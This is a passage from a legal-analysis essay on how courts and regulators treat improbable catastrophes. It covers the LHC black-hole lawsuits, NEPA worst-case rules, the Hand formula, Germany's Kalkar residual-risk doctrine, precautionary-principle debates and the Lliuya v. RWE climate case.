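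Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing because he had shown only a speculative fear and no "credible threat of harm". They added that the American government did not control the collider, so an impact statement would have changed nothing, and that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. These two reasons were enough to decide the case. Judging the threat not credible requires a view of the physics, which the judges' three-page memorandum does not discuss.

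A German citizen living in Zurich asked courts in Germany to make the German government use its CERN membership to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. The courts refused, and in February 2010 the German Constitutional Court (BVerfG) rejected her complaint. Its judges explained more fully than any others what might have persuaded them.

The German state has a constitutional duty to protect life, and the judges held that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Before a research project goes ahead, science must have "practically excluded" an apocalyptic outcome. But the judges left it to the government to weigh scientific opinion and checked only that it had done so responsibly. They also expected the complainant to explain how the disaster would happen. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher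 will end world* (2010), they found her "unable to give a coherent account" of it. Even the scientists she relied on claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Such a danger is legally a residual risk, which everyone must bear. The judges feared that officials would otherwise be unable to tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

The state must therefore rule out a world-ending catastrophe, but only after a citizen has shown how it could plausibly happen. That is a heavy burden for a non-physicist, but it is hard to see how a court could do without it, since anyone can invent a disaster that nobody has refuted.

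A later German decision came closer to ruling on the science. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, an appeal court in Münster rejected a claim because CERN's reports of 2003 and 2008 showed that a hazard was impossible. The court relied for this conclusion on CERN, whose own experiment it was reviewing.

### What environmental review asks about the worst case

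If the United States had owned the collider, NEPA would have applied, and the agency in charge would have had to decide whether to discuss the end of the world in its environmental review. The rules on this have changed several times. Under rules that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978, an agency that lacked important information and could not reasonably obtain it had to describe the worst that could happen and estimate how likely it was. In Sierra Club v. Sigler (1983), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in the bay.

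Agencies objected that one can always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with a duty to discuss "reasonably foreseeable" effects. These included unlikely catastrophes, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court approved the change in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989). The Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State, and the Ninth Circuit had told it to add a worst-case analysis of the harm to a herd of mule deer. The justices unanimously held that NEPA itself had never required such an analysis. They also held that the law prohibits "uninformed" decisions but not unwise ones, which means that an agency that has honestly described a danger may go ahead.

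The 1986 rule left room for dispute about what counts as conjecture. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit considered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's silence about terrorism, which Farber criticised, and held that the Commission could not ignore the possibility of an attack merely because it could not quantify the risk. Another appeals court sided with the Commission in 2009.

The Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in spring 2025, leaving no government-wide rule, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Department of Energy, which had paid most of the American share of the LHC, moved most of its procedures into non-binding guidance. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), a case about a railway for Utah oil, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about which effects to study and in how much depth. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the opinion, which fits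 the worry he had expressed in the tyre case about judges supervising the executive. The statute still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but an agency that leaves out an unlikely catastrophe is now less likely to lose in court.

If the LHC had been built in the United States, the 1978 rule would have required a discussion of black holes. Under the 1986 rule, the builders could have cited CERN's review to show that the danger was conjecture. Neither rule would have let a judge forbid the experiment once the agency had finished its paperwork, so Wagner and Sancho could have won a delay at most.

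### Stopping a danger before anyone is hurt

To stop the collider for good, a plaintiff would have to sue CERN itself and persuade a court that running the collider was unreasonably dangerous. Johnson thought in 2009 that such a suit was possible in Illinois, where CERN had no immunity and where Fermilab was due to process about an eighth of the LHC's data.

American courts seldom issue injunctions against carelessness, though they often act on a mere risk when they issue restraining orders against violent partners or orders that protect trade secrets. Johnson explains that the need rarely arises in other cases. A person who fears careless drivers cannot say which of them will hit her, and a parent whose neighbour fires guns in the front yard can call the police. Such injunctions also pose a logical difficulty, because negligence requires an injury, and someone who drives badly all day without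 hitting anybody has injured no one.

Courts have made exceptions, including one that concerned an unlikely disaster. In Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway (1946), a mining company in eastern Kentucky was removing the coal pillars that held up its mine's roof. The railway below feared that the hillside would slide onto its track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge thought it possible and even probable that the ground would slip, but he refused an injunction. He reasoned that money could pay for a damaged track and that a landslide would kill people only if it happened to hit a train.

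The appeals court reversed. Its judges accepted that such a disaster was unlikely and that few trains used the line. But money cannot make up for a lost life, and they wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". They stopped the mine without asking when the mountain would move. Sixty years earlier, in Fletcher v. Bealey, a judge had refused to stop a waste heap because nobody could say when it might reach the river.

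Johnson considers the case highly relevant to the collider. But "at whatever odds" cannot be a general rule, because every railway, including the one that won this case, gambles with human life at some odds. The decision makes more sense given what was uncertain. Everybody knew that mines cause subsidence, that subsidence can cause landslides and that landslides kill people in trains. The only doubt was whether these familiar events would coincide. With the LHC, the doubt was whether the first step was physically possible. If engineers understood how an accident at the quiet plant could happen, *Harris Stanley* would help the plant's neighbours much more than it would have helped Wagner.

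### Experts with something to lose

A plaintiff who wanted to stop the experiment quickly would ask for a preliminary injunction, which halts an activity until the trial. In the version of the test that Johnson uses, she must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tips "sharply" her way. She can easily show the second, because an injunction would idle thousands of scientists and a machine that had cost perhaps $10 billion, while she says that everyone will die without it. She therefore gets the injunction if her questions are serious, and the judge may have to hear the matter ten days after CERN receives notice.

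The Supreme Court has since made this route harder than Johnson's version suggests. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, it held that the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely. The Ninth Circuit had required only a possibility of harm. Read literally, the Supreme Court's standard would rule out a preliminary injunction against any improbable catastrophe, however terrible.

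A judge who did reach the question would need expert witnesses. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude unreliable science by considering, among other things, whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. Johnson argues that none of these tests helps here. The critics can prove their theory only if the Earth is destroyed, and CERN cannot prove its own by running the machine without apparent harm, since a black hole might be growing unnoticed. As for review, *Physical Review D* published the paper by Giddings and Mangano, while Plaga posted his online, where other physicists read and criticised it. Particle physicists overwhelmingly accept that the LHC is safe, but Johnson gives this little weight because their careers depend on it, and he thinks the remaining experts fear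 for their lives.

Johnson dismisses the tests too quickly. Nobody can safely test whether the LHC will destroy the world, but astronomers, who have no stake in the collider, can check the ages and magnetic fields of eight white dwarfs. They could discover errors in their measurements without harming anybody. Posting a paper online invites criticism but does not ensure that anyone competent reads it. Johnson's objection to general acceptance is stronger. The plaintiffs complained that particle physicists had misjudged the danger of their own experiment, and agreement among particle physicists cannot settle that.

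### When the loss has no limit

Perhaps the judge could avoid the physics by using the Hand formula, under which a defendant must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Here the precaution is to leave the collider switched off, and the burden is the value of the lost research. If the end of humanity is an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes P × L infinite. Giddings and Mangano's phrase, no risk "of any significance", might mean a probability of zero or one in a trillion. Johnson shows that the formula gives opposite answers in these two cases, because the expected loss is zero in the first and infinite in the second.

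Posner had tried to avoid this by putting a price on extinction. In *Catastrophe* he applied cost-benefit analysis to the Long Island collider, assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. The extra pay people demand for dangerous work suggests a value of about $5 million per life, but he cut this to $50,000 because people give little attention to tiny risks. He multiplied by six billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss over ten years was therefore $500 million. He valued the research at $2.1 billion and put its cost at $1.7 billion, so with the expected loss included, the collider's costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million.

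Johnson changed two of these guesses slightly. He valued the research at $350 million a year instead of Posner's $250 million, and a life at $35,000. With those values, the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people, and restoring it lowers the gain to about $950 million. His point still holds that small changes to invented numbers reverse the answer. Most of the reversal comes from the value of the research, a figure Posner admitted he had made up.

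Johnson also objects to lowering the value of a life to $50,000 when a fatal accident is unlikely, because the death is no less a loss. Without that reduction, the estimated loss is much larger. The table compares three ways of valuing it. The last column shows how likely the disaster must be for the expected loss to reach $10 billion, used here as a rough value for the LHC.

| What counts as the loss | Total loss | Expected loss at one in a trillion | Probability at which it reaches $10 billion |
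|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's $50,000 per person, doubled for future people | $600 trillion | $600 | 1 in 60,000 |
| $5 million for each of 6 billion people | $30 quadrillion | $30,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| $129,000 for each year of life until the sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion | $3.87 trillion | 1 in 387 trillion |

With the third valuation, CERN would have to show that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 387 trillion, and almost any other defendant would face a similar burden. Suppose somebody alleges that a new vaccine or a deep mine has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the human race. The expected loss is again $3.87 trillion, more than nearly any project is worth. The defendant cannot refute the claim by measuring a probability that small, so courts would end up ruling for the plaintiffs with the most frightening stories.

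The same argument can be made against an injunction. Hawking called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he was right, an injunction carries the same expected loss of $3.87 trillion as the experiment. If the losses on both sides are infinite, a court cannot use the formula to decide whether to stop the experiment.

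The third valuation treats a year of life five billion years from now as worth as much as one today. Discounting the future gives a lower figure. At 5 per cent interest, all those years are worth about $15 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them comes to $15,000. But at that rate one death today also outweighs two million deaths in 300 years, which few people would defend. Johnson points out that tort law offers a still lower figure, because American courts award nothing for death itself. They compensate relatives, and no relatives would survive a sudden end of the world. So L could be anything from zero to infinity, depending on a moral choice that whoever uses the formula has to make.

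### Judging the scientists instead of the physics

The probability is as doubtful as the loss. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

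Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing disaster. Ord and his colleagues cite evidence that journals in the life sciences retract at least 6.3 papers in every 100,000, and we can take that as the chance that the physicist's argument is wrong. If a wrong argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk from error alone is about 1 in 16 million, 63 times the calculated risk. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number.

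Retractions probably understate the rate of error, because authors resist them. Johnson repeats other examples from Ord and colleagues, including the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954. The bomb's designers left one lithium reaction out of their model, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the five they had predicted. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman outside the danger zone.

The weak point is the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument for safety usually still has a true conclusion, and nobody knows how often the conclusion would be false for black holes. If the figure were one in a billion, a flaw would add almost nothing to the risk. Ord's reasoning can therefore show that a very small estimate is unreliable without showing that the danger is large.

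Johnson proposes that judges examine the quality of a risk assessment, since they cannot check the physics. They would ask whether the theory is too new to trust, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether group loyalty or a tight schedule could have led honest people to neglect a danger, and whether the assessors had something to gain. Judges and juries already deal with human failings of this sort, and courts can order a laboratory to produce its emails and have its staff questioned under oath.

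His strongest evidence concerns the quality of the safety studies. In 2003 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found serious errors of reasoning in both of the main safety papers on the Long Island collider. One paper said the collider could run safely for 500 million years, although its calculation was consistent with a high chance of disaster over that time. In the other, four physicists put an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the risk under one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". At that limit, the expected number of deaths in a world of six billion people would be 1.2 million. After Kent wrote to them, the four physicists revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their opinion about what was acceptable.

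Three of those four physicists planned to use the collider themselves. Giddings had obtained a visiting post at CERN before he wrote the paper with Mangano, and he took it up later. Johnson remarks that a drug company would face a scandal if it sold a medicine on the word of its own employees. He also notes that the language grew more confident as the LHC paper moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano's "no risk of any significance whatsoever" became "no conceivable danger" in the review by Ellis and colleagues, and the committee above them claimed to have excluded "any possibility" of harm.

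Johnson is less convincing about theory. He lists the arguments of 1999 and 2003 as abandoned, which makes the 2008 argument look likely to be abandoned next. But Unruh still thought that black holes almost certainly evaporate, and said that physics would have to be very weird if they did not. CERN's case in 2008 therefore had two arguments, and disaster required both to be wrong. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in a million. They were probably not fully independent, since the same small group of physicists had examined both, but the second argument still made the case considerably stronger.

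More seriously, Johnson's questions would count against almost any ambitious experiment, because new science rests on new theory and the people who understand it best usually work on it. He sets no threshold for stopping an experiment, and after 90 pages he says he is agnostic about the LHC. Biased people can also be right, and Giddings's post at CERN does not affect the evidence from white dwarfs. The same questions apply to the critics. Two journals had rejected Rössler's work, and the physicists whose black-hole model Plaga borrowed later argued that the LHC was safe.

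A court that finds a safety assessment poor has good reason to order a better one. Johnson mostly considers whether to grant an injunction, but some of his own sources suggest something less drastic. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero wanted two teams, one to assess an experiment objectively and the other to try to prove it dangerous. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk in advance and to have people with no stake in the experiment check whether it met the limit. American judges can appoint their own experts, and a judge who thought CERN's review was not independent enough could have asked a few astrophysicists to examine it before the collider reached full energy. Such a review would cost little compared with the machine, so a court could reasonably order it on much weaker evidence than a ban would require. It need not have delayed the experiment either, because the electrical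 fault of September 2008 kept the LHC from colliding protons for 14 months, long enough for outsiders to work through the argument of Plaga's that Giddings and Mangano had left unanswered.

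## The Kalkar reactor: how much precaution a state owes its citizens

When German judges dismissed the collider complaint in 2010, they relied on the idea of residual risk, which their court had developed in 1978 in a dispute over a nuclear reactor. The reactor, the SNR-300, was a fast breeder, which runs on plutonium and can make more of it as it operates. The authorities issued its first construction permit in December 1972, for a site at Kalkar on the lower Rhine, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. Kommers (1997), in *Kalkar Case 1*, translates the main passages of the court's decision.

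The farmer lost in the first court. On appeal, judges in Münster thought that parliament needed to set clearer rules for a technology with such consequences than the general wording of the Atomic Energy Act provided. In August 1977 they concluded that section 7 of the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed fast breeders, because it violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, according to an abstract of their ruling, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*. They referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

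That court upheld the Act on 8 August 1978. Its judges agreed that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear power, but found that parliament had done so. Kalkar was a prototype, and nobody could yet know what a whole industry of breeders would lead to. The judges left that forecast to politicians because they had no legal criteria for making a better one, but they required parliament to reconsider its decision if new dangers came to light.

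### The duty to protect and the state of science

The German constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees everyone's right to life and physical integrity. Such a right mainly restrains the state, for example by limiting when the police may shoot. In a 1975 ruling on abortion, the Constitutional Court added that the state must also protect life against other people. At Kalkar the danger came from a private operator, but it could not build without a state licence. Because a nuclear accident could be so severe, the judges found that the state had a duty to protect people even if the probability of one was remote.

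Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The Constitutional Court compared this with two weaker standards. A statute can refer to generally recognised technical rules. Officials then need only find out what most practising engineers think, but the rules lag behind new discoveries. A statute can also refer to the state of the art, which lets officials demand newer methods but makes it harder for them to establish what is required. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to scientific knowledge itself. If a precaution is scientifically necessary but nobody can yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence.

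The German test is stricter than the Hand formula because it leaves out the cost of the precaution. The standard also rises as scientists learn more, which the judges called a "dynamic protection" of fundamental rights. A limit fixed in a statute would have protected people only against the dangers its drafters knew about.

### Practical reason and the residual risk

Some opponents of nuclear power wanted more than this. *wehrt euch leistet widerstand*, an essay from the civil rights group Humanistische Union, argued that the right to life forbids even a calculated risk to bystanders. It said the state must exclude the risk altogether, because calculated dangers eventually happen, usually sooner than calculated. The essay cited an administrative court in Freiburg in support.

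The Constitutional Court rejected this view in the best-known passage of the decision. The judges wrote that a rule excluding every danger to fundamental rights with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licence for any technology. Society, they said, has to make do with estimates based on "practical reason". Uncertainty beyond that threshold, known as the residual risk, is inescapable, and all citizens must bear it.

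The threshold also avoids the problem that an unlimited loss caused for the Hand formula in the collider dispute, because a German court first asks whether the disaster is a practical possibility. If it isn't, the size of the loss doesn't matter.

For risks above the threshold, the judges held that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the more serious the consequences, the lower it must be. But they gave no number and did not say how much lower the probability must be for a worse accident. They left both to the executive, which they thought better able than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures.

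The Netherlands, a few miles from Kalkar, later quantified the same idea in its policy on hazardous chemical sites. An accident that kills ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred no more than once in 10 million. Each tenfold rise in deaths therefore requires a hundredfold fall in probability. The quiet plant, which could kill a million people, would need an annual chance of disaster below one in a quadrillion. If the probability had to fall only in proportion to the deaths, the limit would be one in 10 billion. The plant's actual chance of one in a million exceeds both limits. Although the limits differ by a factor of 100,000, either would satisfy the German judges' formula.

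Supporters of nuclear power have also read too much into the passage. *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer by the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, quotes it to argue that Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power was unconstitutional because politicians had ignored practical reason. But the judges were explaining how much safety a citizen can demand. They did not say that the state must accept every risk below that level, and they had left the basic choice for or against nuclear power to parliament.

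Politicians stopped the reactor that the judges had allowed. Its builders finished it in 1985, but the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to give up nuclear energy, and the plant never got its operating licence. The project ended in March 1991, according to the history *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*.

### An airliner and a nuclear store

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised the question of where the limits of practical reason lie. In November 2003 the German authorities licensed a store for spent fuel at the Brunsbüttel nuclear power station, near the mouth of the Elbe. The store could hold up to 80 steel casks for 40 years, behind concrete walls 1.2 metres thick. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued because he feared that terrorists would crash an airliner into the store or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

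A court in Schleswig dismissed his claim in 2007. Its judges reasoned that terrorists attack the state and the public, so the duty to guard against them protects everyone and gives no individual a right to sue. For a similar reason, Judge Sentelle had doubted that Americans could sue over a risk they share with the general public.

Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), reversed that decision. It held that an attack would endanger everyone the radiation could reach, whatever the terrorists' motives, and that the number of people exposed does not change the risk to each one. In the methyl bromide case, the D.C. Circuit had instead counted how many of NRDC's half million members would fall ill. Under the German approach, each neighbour of the quiet plant could sue over their own risk. But each neighbour would have the same claim whether a plant endangered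 ten people or a million, so the agency that sets the safety standard has to give larger disasters the extra weight that Kalkar requires.

The government had argued that an attack of this kind was a residual risk, or close to one. The interior ministry considered a deliberate crash improbable but could not rule it out. The judges held that this assessment did not make the risk residual. They thought it absurd to require precautions against a mere cause for concern while treating precautions against a clearly recognised accident as optional. Only risk that nobody can reduce further counts as inescapable.

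The neighbour still had to describe a course of events that exposed a gap in the protection, was too likely to count as residual risk and could seriously harm him. The court would then check only whether the agency had used adequate data and current science, and would not estimate the risk itself. Much of the evidence was secret. He received the official study of an attack on the casks with large parts removed, and complained that it relied on firing tests from 1992. To show that such an attack was realistic, he cited an activist's confession to firing armour-piercing rockets in 1982 at a reactor under construction near Lyon.

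He won in June 2013, when the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the court that had dismissed his claim six years earlier, cancelled the licence. By then the store held nine casks, and there was nowhere else to put them. The licence finally lapsed after a further ruling in January 2015, and the supervisory authority then ordered the store to keep operating, according to BASE's *Progress in licensing procedures*, a page by the federal office for nuclear waste safety. The operator applied for a new licence in November 2015. The office was still working on the application almost ten years later, when it completed its assessment of the environmental effects, BASE's *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* (2025). A later paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists the store as still running without a valid licence.

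The Federal Administrative Court of Germany, the country's highest administrative court, returned to the threshold in its *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021), which concerned Isar 1, a Bavarian reactor that had closed in 2011. An environmental association objected that new storage areas for low- and medium-level waste had no protection against an aircraft attack. The judges accepted that such an attack was a residual risk because they found it "utterly inconceivable" that terrorists would aim at a waste yard when a large reactor building stood beside it. The lower court had gone further and called an attack on the closed reactor itself a residual risk, since the reactor no longer split atoms or supplied power. The judges held that this was a mistake, because closure made an attack less likely but did not remove all likelihood of one, and the building had still contained fuel when the authorities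 granted the licence.

These distinctions are sensible, and the judges reached them without estimating any probabilities. They compared targets, asked what an attacker would want and considered how much radioactive material each place held. This approach works for terrorism because judges know something about human motives, but it would have helped them much less with the physics of black holes.

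### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The German word for the precaution in section 7 is *Vorsorge*. The English term "precautionary principle" is a translation of *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which German officials applied to air pollution in the 1970s. The principle has since spread through environmental law in widely differing versions.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay but does not require anybody to act. The much stronger World Charter for Nature, a UN resolution of 1982, states that an activity should not go ahead if people do not fully understand the harm it could do. A group of scientists and activists who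 met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof.

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, considers the weak version sensible. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that the strong version is incoherent because it forbids every option. It prohibits any step that might cause serious harm until someone proves the step safe, but every option might cause serious harm, including a ban or doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease.

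Nuclear power is one of Sunstein's examples, because a country that gives it up may burn more coal. Germany did so for some years after 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The casks at Brunsbüttel present the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since both moving them and leaving them in place carry risks.

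Sunstein argues that so many people find the strong principle useful because they apply it only to the dangers they notice. They remember vivid accidents, fear losses more than they value gains, and tend to trust nature over technology. Someone who has watched a film about a meltdown will think the principle forbids reactors, and may not realize that it also forbids coal.

### One choice under two rules

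Suppose a government must choose between a coal plant and a reactor, each of which will run for 50 years. The coal plant's smoke will kill ten people a year, or 500 in all. The reactor will kill nobody unless it has a major accident, which would kill 100,000.

| | Coal plant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if all goes well | 500 | 0 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 500 | 100,000 |
| Average deaths if the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 10 |
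| Average deaths if the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favors the coal plant even if the chance of a reactor accident is one in a billion. But expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, favors the reactor if that chance is below 1 in 200.

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi argued that such cases discredit maximin. He imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and because the plane might crash, she should stay in New York under maximin. The rule's result also depends on which worst cases an analyst lists. If the analyst adds a one-in-a-billion chance that emissions from the coal plant set off a disaster killing 200,000 people, the reactor becomes the maximin choice, though the average death toll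 hardly changes.

Expected value has a different weakness, because it cannot settle the choice if one group of engineers puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. Somebody must first decide which group to believe. Farber's pessimism weight, α, does not remove the problem either. With these figures, any α above 0.005 favours coal, so almost everyone who uses his method would reach the same answer as maximin.

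Sunstein's replacement rules lie between the two. One, proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is that people facing irreversible harm should be willing to pay for time to learn, much as investors pay for an option. Suppose draining a marsh would earn $12 million but has a one-in-five chance of destroying a plant worth $50 million. Draining it today is worth $2 million on average. A $1 million survey that shows whether the plant is there raises the average to $8.6 million, after the survey's cost, because the owner will drain the marsh only if the plant is absent. Sunstein adds that precautions can be irreversible too, since the money spent on them usually can't be recovered.

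Sunstein's rule for catastrophes starts from expected value, which officials must take seriously even when the probability is low. They should count a disaster's indirect losses, such as panic and economic collapse, and may pay extra for a margin of safety. If the government in the example counted each death in a reactor accident as ten, it would build the reactor only if the chance of an accident were below 1 in 2,000. Sunstein allows maximin in a few cases, when nobody can assign probabilities, one option has a far worse outcome than the others, and avoiding that outcome does not mean giving up too much.

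### What the defenders reply

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin in much the same way, using conditions borrowed from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face some alternatives with outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. The New Yorker's choice does not meet these conditions, because she cares a good deal about the better job and has good statistics on flying. The government's choice does not meet them either, because no one should be content with a minimum that includes 500 deaths from coal.

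Noah Sachs, a law professor, defends the strong principle more directly in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He reads it as a rule about the burden of proof, like the rule that a company must show a new drug is safe enough before selling it. Few people call this system incoherent, although it delays useful medicines. Regulators can weigh the risks of refusing a drug when they decide what counts as safe enough. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, adds a test of consistency in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). If a version of the principle is strict enough to recommend a ban, it must not also condemn the ban. Someone who fears reactors on thin evidence must therefore take equally thin evidence against coal just as seriously.

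These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but they give up the literal strong version to do so. Sachs's point is the most useful for law, because courts and agencies constantly decide who must prove what. German nuclear law divides the burden between the operator, who must satisfy the agency that the damage is practically excluded on the scientific evidence, and a neighbour who then goes to court, who must describe a plausible way it could still happen. Sunstein's objection remains strong against anyone who only settles who must prove what. When the state refuses a licence, it should have to say what people will use instead and whom that will harm.

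A different defence would limit the principle to ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for such risks because small chances accumulate. A society that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin every year has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined within a thousand years. They applied the argument to genetically modified crops, which they thought could spread harm worldwide, but not to nuclear power on a modest scale, because the damage from a reactor is local. Many biologists dispute their claim about crops. Their arithmetic is correct, but it cannot show whether a particular activity could cause ruin, which was also the point in dispute over the collider.

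### The World Court on probability and severity

In an advisory opinion on climate change issued on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, considered how much precaution states owe one another. The General Assembly had asked for the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges held unanimously that customary international law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, whether or not they have joined a climate treaty.

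The duty requires due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent harm, including laws that bind private companies, but it does not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. How much it must do depends on its resources, current science and how serious the threat is. For climate change, the judges set a "stringent" standard. They treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a government may not delay action because some scientific uncertainty remains.

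The judges also held that a risk of significant harm depends on both the probability of the harm and its severity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had taken the same approach in its 2001 articles on cross-border harm. Under the articles, states must guard against a high probability of significant harm and also against "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". On this reading, the duty covers a nuclear plant near a border even if a disaster there is unlikely.

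The judges who gave the opinion never had to decide how likely a doubtful catastrophe must be before a state has to act, because scientists agree about the causes and main effects of climate change. Like the Kalkar court, they did not say how far severity makes up for low probability. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had avoided the same question in 2021, when young people challenged the country's climate law. It found no breach of the duty to protect life, on which governments have wide discretion. The claimants won because the court treated fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", which the law infringed by leaving too much of the work of cutting emissions to the years after 2030.

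An advisory opinion is not binding, and only states can bring a case before the ICJ. A state that does so will probably have to prove the danger. In its 2010 ruling on Argentina's complaint about a pulp mill across the river in Uruguay, the ICJ held that a precautionary approach might help judges interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

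## Lliuya v. RWE: proving a threat that has many causes

Eight weeks before the ICJ set out states' obligations to one another over climate change, a German appeal court ruled on what the power company RWE might owe a homeowner, Saúl Luciano Lliuya. He is a farmer and mountain guide who co-owns a house in Huaraz, in the Peruvian Andes. Lake Palcacocha, about 25 kilometres away at 4,560 metres, holds glacial meltwater behind a natural wall of rubble. The wall broke in 1941, and the flood destroyed large parts of the city and killed several thousand people. The authorities have since built dams, but the lake grew from just under 4 million cubic metres in 2003 to more than 17 million in 2009. They then added siphons and a warning system.

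In 2015 Lliuya sued RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, with the support of the environmental group Germanwatch. He wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of lowering the lake further, in proportion to its share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions since 1965, which he first put at 0.47 per cent and later at 0.38 per cent. In May 2025 the appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), dismissed his claim. The judges accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for the cost of protection against the effects of climate change, but found that Lliuya had not proved a concrete danger to his own house.

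### Suing before the flood

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets owners demand that anyone interfering with their property end the interference. Courts have long extended this to interference that has not happened yet. In such cases, the owner must show that a specific source of danger threatens damage soon and with "sufficient probability". The owner doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless or broke any law, because the section protects against a result the owner has no duty to tolerate. RWE's permits and emissions certificates were therefore no defence.

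Lliuya wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of draining a glacial lake, not to stop burning coal. Under section 1004, the person responsible for a threat may have to take active steps against it. If they flatly refuse, the owner can do the work and bill them. Lliuya could not afford to drain the lake before suing, so the judges let him ask in advance for a ruling that RWE would owe its share of whatever he had to pay.

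That share was tiny. RWE's lawyers divided the cost of the works among about 50,000 inhabitants. If the works cost €5 million, each inhabitant would owe €100, and RWE would owe Lliuya 38 cents of his €100. Lliuya had to advance €20,000 for experts for the court to hear the evidence, according to a press release from the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2017). This is the access bias that Gillette and Krier described, and few people would bring such a case without an organisation behind them.

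As a fallback, Lliuya asked that RWE permanently remove 81,780 cubic metres of water from the lake, or 0.47 per cent of 17.4 million. He kept that figure after lowering the share he attributed to RWE to 0.38 per cent, which would give about 66,000 cubic metres. By RWE's account, the siphons could drain more than either amount in a day. Both sides agreed that removing that much water would not end the risk.

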